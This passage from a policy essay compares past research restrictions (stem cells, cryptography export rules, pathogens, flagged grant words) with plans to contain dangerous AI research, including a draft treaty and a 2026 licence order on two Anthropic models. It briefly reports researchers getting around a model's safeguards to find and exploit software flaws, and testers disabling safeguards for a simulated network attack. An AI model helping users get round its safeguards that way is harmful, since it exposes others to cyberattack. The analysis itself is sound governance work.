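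Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how far this set American research back. They took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separately for the United States and other countries. For comparison they did the same with RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that took off in the same year, 1998, and that the policy did not affect. With $S$ for the growth in papers citing stem cell work and $R$ for the growth in those citing RNA interference, their estimate amounts to

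$$\frac{S_{\text{US}}/S_{\text{other}}}{R_{\text{US}}/R_{\text{other}}}$$

where 1 means no effect. They found about 0.41 for 2002–2003, a relative loss of 59 percent, and 0.71 for 2004–2007. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish the ratio from 1.

The estimated loss for 2001 is 51 percent, but the policy was announced that August, too late in the year to be the main cause. Furman and colleagues attribute the loss to uncertainty around the 2000 presidential election, after which the new administration put pending stem cell grants on hold. Scientists seem to have reacted to the expectation of a rule, as some may be doing now with the NSF ban.

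The ratio also overstates the American loss if the policy led other countries to speed up their research. That probably happened, since scientists in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall loss. Between 1999 and 2010, the United States produced 34 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and more than its 29 percent of other stem cell research. The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers in the field's first five years, so an early dip hardly affects a share calculated over the whole period. Furman and colleagues counted a much broader set of papers. Their 16 papers drew about 500 citations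 a year on average, so most of the citing papers must have discussed the discoveries without being stem cell studies by the narrower definition.

### How American stem cell research recovered

Non-federal money helped first. Furman and colleagues estimate an average loss of about 33 percent at the top 25 American research universities and 46 percent elsewhere. The top universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Several of its scientists ran separate laboratories to keep federally funded equipment away from the newer cell lines. State governments also gave grants, but the first came in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

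Foreign partners also helped American research recover. The number of papers with only American authors fell the most, while the number by Americans with foreign coauthors fell in 2001 and then showed no further effect. Vakili and colleagues found that Americans chose partners in countries with permissive rules 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Limiting a topic therefore pushed American scientists towards foreign colleagues, whereas research security rules push them away. But collaboration can explain only part of the recovery, because about 70 percent of American papers in the field still had no foreign author.

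The policy most clearly affected the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American output on this topic fell by about 6 percent relative to the rest of American stem cell research. Scientists in permissive countries took up much of that work, especially before 2006.

Countries that went further than the United States saw a much larger effect. Germany, Italy, Japan and seven others restricted the research itself, often by law. Together they produced 11 percent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 percent of other stem cell papers and 25 percent of papers on RNA interference. Public attitudes may explain some of the gap, but a donor could not help a German biologist get around a ban the way one could help a Harvard biologist get around a funding limit.

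### A list of flagged words

A funder can discourage a topic without formally excluding it. In early 2025, American agencies began screening grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", and newspapers published lists of the words. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) measured how economists reacted. Economists post working papers soon after writing them, so a change of topic shows up quickly.

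The study compared economists at universities that rely heavily on federal research money with economists at other American universities. In the first group, the share of papers that used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the second, or about 30 papers a year out of roughly 1,200. About half of the drop came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so economists changed some of their topics as well as their vocabulary.

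The drop also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests a chilling effect more than a direct loss of grants. The result is somewhat fragile, because the effect halved and was no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues followed individual authors and classified them only by their own university.

Stem cell scientists found other money and continued their research, while some of these economists dropped topics they could have pursued without a grant. This may be because the stem cell policy had a precise boundary that biologists could check by looking up the date of a cell line. Nobody could be sure which statements about women would lead a university to lose its funding.

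### Cryptography

Cryptography resembles machine learning more than either biological case does, because a researcher can print the controlled item in a paper or post it online. Until 1996 the US government classed most encryption software as a munition, and exporters needed a State Department licence. No published study appears to have estimated how this affected research. Such an estimate would be difficult because academic cryptography barely existed before the 1970s and government cryptographers worked in secret.

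In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, warned the IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at an international symposium might break export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his group's work anyway. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT posted thousands of copies of a report on RSA, their new encryption method, and published it in a journal in 1978. That year the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional. From then on researchers were effectively free to publish such ideas, although some agreed to let the NSA look at their papers first.

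Software stayed under export controls. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, but not of a disk containing source code printed in the book. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

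The controls had more effect on commercial products. Companies could readily export mass-market software only if its encryption was weak, usually with a 40-bit key. Such a key has $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found a key by trial and error in about eight days, using idle time on ordinary workstations. Software companies kept producing weakened versions for foreign customers, and some web servers still accepted export-grade encryption in 2015, which left their users open to attack.

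The government relaxed the rules in stages. It moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient system at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it allowed the export of most retail products with keys of any length after a review. Published source code no longer needed a review. American companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. Online shopping needed strong encryption. In a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, judges had ruled that source code was protected speech, but the courts had not settled the question when the government changed the rules.

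### What made enforcement easier or harder

Four conditions help explain why these rules worked differently. The cases are few and differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much each condition mattered.

| Condition | Pathogens | Stem cells | Cryptography | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical materials | Samples | Cell lines | None | Advanced chips, for the largest models |
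| Dependence on public money | High | Moderate | Low | Higher at universities, low at companies |
| Number of laboratories | Over 400 registered sites in 2012 | A handful before 2001, then many more | Anyone with a computer | Very many, but few can train the largest models |
| Foreign alternatives | Many | Britain, Israel, Singapore and others | Hundreds of products | Many, above all in China |

The pathogen rules were enforceable only because an inspector can check a freezer against a register, though Morse notes that many select agents also occur in nature. Most academic machine learning offers nothing comparable to inspect. The exception is training the largest models, which takes thousands of advanced chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But a trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who obtains a copy can pass it on as easily as people passed on PGP.

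A government can use funding conditions to influence only those who need its money. The select agent rules apply to every laboratory, whoever funds it, but the American policy of May 2024 on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential did not. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy covered only government-funded research, and that extending it to private work would have required new regulations or a new law. In machine learning, a grant condition would apply to the invented professor but not to companies that pay for their own research, where the most expensive experiments mostly take place.

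The American government registered more than 400 sites and approved over 13,000 people to work with select agents, which suggests that it could handle a large number of laboratories. Vetting everyone in machine learning would be a far larger job. At the average team size for AI papers, NeurIPS 2025 alone would involve more than 20,000 names, counting repeats. A scheme limited to the organisations that can train the largest models would cover far fewer people, but it would have to keep expanding if better methods or cheaper chips let smaller laboratories do the same work.

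No American rule on a topic stopped research in other countries. CSET found American-affiliated authors on only about half of the papers it identified on adding or removing functions in pathogens. If the United States alone restricted a machine learning topic, Chinese laboratories could continue working on it, and American researchers could work with colleagues in countries that allowed it, as the stem cell scientists did. Current research security rules would make that harder with a partner in Shanghai but would do little to prevent it with one in London or Toronto.

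## Testing a plan to contain research on dangerous capabilities

A plan to contain research on a dangerous AI capability, such as automated hacking, depends on several assumptions. Someone has to identify the dangerous research early, and the rule has to apply to the people who do it. The rule has to reduce that research more than other research, without causing it to move elsewhere or continue under another name. Reducing collaboration has to slow the spread of knowledge, and the benefit of the delay has to outweigh the harm the rule does. A government might accept losing some harmless research, but it gains little if the dangerous work moves or the knowledge spreads anyway.

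### A draft agreement to stop research towards superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects that superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that MIRI staff wrote to prevent this. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

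The draft would prohibit training a model using more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations, while smaller runs would need no approval. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility.

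These limits would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{24}$ operations today would take only $10^{22}$ after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years}$$

Sixteen H100s can perform $10^{22}$ operations in about a week, and under the draft they could do so without an inspector.

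The draft therefore also restricts research on large improvements in training general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, chip manufacturing and the design of better AI chips. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others collaborate on it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted if it did not advance general capabilities.

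No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### The licence requirement on two Anthropic models

The United States tried a much narrower restriction on June 12, 2026. The Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that day to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

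Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the order was new. The department had previously tried to control model weights, but not access to a running model. Its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The order also relied partly on powers over military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet its requirement covered every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

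The government reportedly acted because researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed included only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. It dropped the requirement for both models on June 30, in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the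 government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The licence requirement restricted the use of finished models and lasted 18 days, so it is only a partial test of containment. It does show how quickly a government can act against a company and how hard it is to limit the effect to the people it targets.

### One rival's rule and a restriction both accept

Most of the evidence on research security comes from rules that one rival imposed on another. A country restricted this way has strong reason to look for another partner or build its own alternative, and even an ally may do so. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares the Anthropic order to American control of GPS. The United States degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington. China also built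 its own system.

If both rivals accept a restriction, each has a reason to comply as long as it believes the other is complying. The invented professor's former student could not continue prohibited work by moving from Shanghai Jiao Tong to Tsinghua, because his own government would forbid it there too. The records of the China Initiative and the Entity List can't show how well this would work, since China's government never supported those measures. Each side would also have to detect cheating by the other, which is why so much of the MIRI draft concerns inspections.

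Two of its drafters had compared the approaches earlier, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under an internationally agreed halt, and high under an American national project that seeks control over AI worldwide. These ratings are their own assessments, and the low ones assume that countries have already agreed to the halt.

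The United States and China have not agreed to a plan like this. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) does not limit research. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how this would work.

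### Identifying dangerous research early

Dangerous research is probably a small part of machine learning, so most of the work that even careful reviewers flag would be harmless. Suppose 50 of 10,000 planned papers would materially help someone build a dangerous capability. Reviewers who recognise 80 percent of those and wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest would stop 40 dangerous papers, miss the other 10, and stop about 500 harmless ones.

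Some important advances also look ordinary at first. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer tested it mainly on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. An official reading a proposal for that research could reasonably have classed it as work on a specific application, which the draft would leave unrestricted.

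Defenders can reply that nobody has to predict which paper will matter if the rule covers a whole category. The draft does this by restricting any large improvement in training general-purpose AI, and it creates an office to answer researchers' questions and update the definitions. But a category this broad includes a lot of academic machine learning. The hypothetical professor wants to train image models with less computation. Those models are not general-purpose, but her method might work just as well on language models, and she won't know how much computation it saves until she has done the research.

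A narrower target would be easier to define. Reviewers could probably recognise a project to automate attacks on power grids from its title. The Anthropic dispute suggests that reviewers would still disagree about some projects, because the company and the government could not agree on how dangerous a finished model was after both had seen it tested.

### Reaching the people who do the work

Unlike a grant condition, the MIRI draft would also bind companies that pay for their own research. It relies on few people working at the frontier.

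Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, because some companies publish no usable list. They believe only hundreds of these people are critical. A register of 5,000 is practical, since the United States has approved more than twice as many people to work with dangerous pathogens. But they also estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so the task is manageable only if the smaller group is the one that matters.

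The need for chips is the best reason to think research on dangerous capabilities can be contained, because a researcher outside the leading companies can't easily test a good idea at full scale. Containment also gets support from the Anthropic case, where one letter from the Commerce Department took effect within hours. The draft is weakest against research that needs little computing power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on an alternative to current methods might involve only a few people with ordinary hardware, whom inspectors could easily miss.

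### Reducing dangerous work more than other work

Past rules give little reason to expect the plan to affect only the research it targets. In the experiment, American scientists and policymakers reacted to a Chinese partner in environmental science much as they did to one in robotics. The Anthropic order targeted foreigners, but American customers also lost access because the company could not separate the two groups in time.

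The strongest evidence for the plan's defenders is that prosecutions changed behaviour. Chinese researchers who relied on American collaborators lost an estimated 8 percent of their joint papers after 2018, even though coauthorship was never a crime. A law that made certain research punishable by prison might deter much more.

This shows that governments can frighten researchers away from some activities, but they may not be able to choose which ones, since the fear after 2018 spread well beyond the people under investigation. The stem cell rule at least had a clear boundary, whereas the MIRI draft restricts methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. A cautious university lawyer could apply those words to much of the university's computer science research.

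A planner who fears a catastrophe may accept that loss, but it could still weaken the plan. The draft relies partly on whistleblowers, and researchers who think a rule is unreasonable have less reason to report violations.

### Stopping the work from moving or changing its name

The evidence on displacement supports containment more than critics often assume. Researchers in China who lost American coauthors did not replace the lost papers by working with Chinese partners. But when the United States limited federal money for stem cell research, scientists found other funders and worked more with colleagues in countries with more permissive rules.

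Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. Both figures are rough guesses. To extend the delay, the draft would deny advanced chips to countries that don't join.

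Renaming is harder to detect. A laboratory could describe work on automated hacking as software testing, and the description might be accurate, since both involve finding flaws. Under the draft, inspectors would verify that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. This is a better check than reading abstracts, because a new method in a declared run would be evidence of prohibited research. It would miss anyone who developed the method on a few chips and kept it out of declared facilities.

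### Does less collaboration slow the spread?

Suppose a rule reduces coauthorship between two countries. The effect on the flow of relevant knowledge depends on how much of it coauthorship carried and on how much of the loss people replace by reading papers, downloading models or finding other partners:

$$\text{fall in total flow} = s \times c \times (1 - r)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the relevant knowledge that passes through coauthorship, $c$ is the fraction by which a rule cuts coauthorship, and $r$ is the fraction of the loss that people replace. In an invented example, if $s$ is 10 percent, $c$ is 40 percent and $r$ is 50 percent, the total flow of knowledge falls by 0.10 × 0.40 × (1 − 0.50), or 2 percent.

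| Assumption changed | Fall in total flow |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Rule cuts coauthorship by 8% instead of 40% | 0.4% |
| Rule ends all coauthorship | 5% |
| Nobody replaces any of the loss | 4% |
| Rule ends all coauthorship and nobody replaces any of it | 10% |
| People replace 90% of the loss | 0.4% |
| Coauthorship carries 2% of the knowledge | 0.4% |
| Coauthorship carries 50% of the knowledge | 10% |

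The most important number is the share of the flow that occurs through coauthorship, because a rule on coauthorship cannot reduce the flow by more than that share, even if it ends all joint papers and nobody finds a substitute. This number is also the least certain, since no published study appears to have measured it for machine learning.

A 2 percent fall in the flow would lengthen a 24-month project by only about two weeks, to 24/0.98 ≈ 24.5 months, if progress were proportional to the flow.

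Defenders of the rule can object that some pieces of knowledge matter more than others. Suppose a rival needs 50 pieces of knowledge to build a system and can read about 49 of them. The last is a trick for keeping a large training run stable, which only a coauthor would have mentioned, and rediscovering it takes eight months. The rule has withheld only one piece but delayed the project by up to eight months. This is a good argument for protecting specific secrets but a weaker one for restricting coauthorship in general, because most joint papers will not involve such a trick and a former employee could also pass it on.

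The MIRI draft would affect far more than coauthorship, because it would also stop people from publishing and teaching prohibited research. If a rule cut every channel by 40 percent and people replaced half the loss, the flow would fall by 20 percent and the 24-month project would take 30 months.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether this kind of secrecy violates free speech.

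### When a delay is worth the cost

A short delay may be enough if someone has a specific use for the time. In June 2026 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos before it restored general access. Organisations with early access can look for flaws in their own systems and fix them before attackers have an equally capable model. If the repairs take three months, a six-month delay is enough, even if the capability spreads everywhere afterwards.

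Scher and colleagues want to halt progress until researchers know how to make a superintelligent AI pursue the goals its developers intend. They think this could take decades, but they estimate that an American pause would gain six months. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies drastic measures. A risk that large can justify such measures, but only if they lower the risk.

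How long a technical lead lasts is disputed. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, and argues that countries should not give up safety rules for such a temporary lead. The same reasoning would count against a containment plan meant only to preserve a lead.

A gap in scores is a poor measure of a gap in time. Suppose a rival always trails the leader by six months. The leader scores 80 on a test today and scored 71 six months ago, so the rival is nine points behind. Later, when both are close to the maximum, the leader scores 97 and had 95 six months earlier. The gap has shrunk to two points, but the rival is still six months behind.

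Tests on harder tasks show a larger gap. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish that month. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had that full advantage. A delay of some months therefore looks possible in this area, but no government can recall a model once its developer has published it.

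The harm outlasts the delay if other countries stop trusting the country that imposed it. After the Anthropic order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. If they move to Chinese open models, the US government will have less influence over what they use the next time it wants to impose restrictions.

### Companies that don't publish and collaborators that aren't human

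Publication records cover only the machine learning research that people choose to publish. If a company stops publishing on a topic, it may have ended the work or made it secret, and counting papers doesn't reveal which. This is a bigger problem when testing a containment plan than a research security rule, because a plan that forbids publication will reduce the number of new papers whether or not the research stops.

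Even the size of the workforce is uncertain. Scher and colleagues left Anthropic and xAI out of their count of contributors because the companies gave too little detail. Company data on coauthorship would also miss collaboration within a firm. For example, the June order could have split teams at Anthropic by nationality for two weeks without changing the author list of any paper.

A planner can instead look at chip purchases, electricity use, job changes and what new models can do. Tests like the one on Kimi K3 measure the spread of a capability directly, but only after a company has released a model, and they don't show how its researchers learned to build it.

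AI agents make the records harder to interpret. Suppose a former student in Shanghai used to need the professor in Michigan to write and debug his experiments, and now an agent does that work. They stop publishing together, and an analyst might attribute the change to an unrelated security rule. If a rule did cut off the professor's help, the agent replaces part of it. In the calculation above, raising the replaced fraction from 50 to 90 percent reduces the rule's effect from 2 percent to 0.4 percent.

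Agents would also weaken the plan to monitor a few thousand people, because a small team could do the work of a large one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing prohibited research. In August 2025 they judged that AI systems did not obviously contribute enough to research for this difficulty to matter much. Agents have improved a great deal since, so a treaty today would probably have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

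Agents are easier to control than people in one respect, because a company can log every request to a model on its own servers but can't log private conversations between scientists. An order like the one to Anthropic would then work much like a ban on a foreign coauthor, since researchers abroad would lose a collaborator they rely on. They could switch to an open model on their own chips, if one is good enough.

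### What a planner should measure

A planner should start collecting collaboration data before the rule is announced, and the data should go back at least five years. The planner also needs a comparison group, such as Chinese papers with partners in a country outside the agreement. If both rivals join, neither country's partners can serve as a comparison for the other's, so comparisons with papers on harmless topics become more important.

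| What to track | Baseline before the announcement | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | Papers and grant applications, split into restricted and harmless topics | Harmless topics lose as much as restricted ones |
| Displacement | Work on the restricted topics by domestic teams and in other countries | It grows by about as much as joint work falls |
| Renaming | The datasets, methods and code that restricted papers use | The same material appears under new descriptions |
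| Spread | Months between a result in one country and its reproduction in another | The interval doesn't get longer |
| Capability | Scores of both countries' models on a fixed set of difficult tasks | The rival's lag in months keeps shrinking |
| People | Job changes, departures and visa applications | Experts leave for countries outside the scheme |

The time it takes others to reproduce a result is the most useful of these indicators, because containment is meant to lengthen it. If joint papers fell but reproduction time did not change, that would mean the rule had ended collaborations without slowing the spread of capabilities. Reproduction time can be measured only when both the original result and the reproduction become public, so for secret work the planner would need intelligence reports or tests of released models.

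The planner should also write down in advance what would count as failure and when the rule will expire. Otherwise officials can defend the rule after almost any outcome, by saying that it is working if joint papers fall and that it needs to be stricter if they don't. Independent researchers should have confidential access to applications and refusals, since published papers don't show who gave up before applying.

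### Protecting joint safety research

Rivals need some joint research to make a shared restriction work, because each has to trust the inspectors' methods. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests. In the early 1960s the Americans also shared with the Soviets basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, since an accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too.

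A project labeled safety research can still be harmful. Training language models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made them both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues suggest checking whether a joint project would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm.

By these criteria, they consider shared safety protocols and verification research more suitable for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. A method for confirming how much computation a training run used reveals little about how to train a better model, whereas testing whether a model can help attack a country's power grid may require details of the grid. Verification research also has risks, since a partner could hide a flaw in a tool and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and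 colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws in them.

A containment rule should name the kinds of joint safety research it permits and give researchers an office that answers questions within days. The permission also has to cover visas and grants, or a legal project could still end because a consular officer denies a student a visa. Most American safety papers have no foreign coauthor, so there are few enough joint projects for officials to ask each team every year whether it is still working and, if not, why it stopped.
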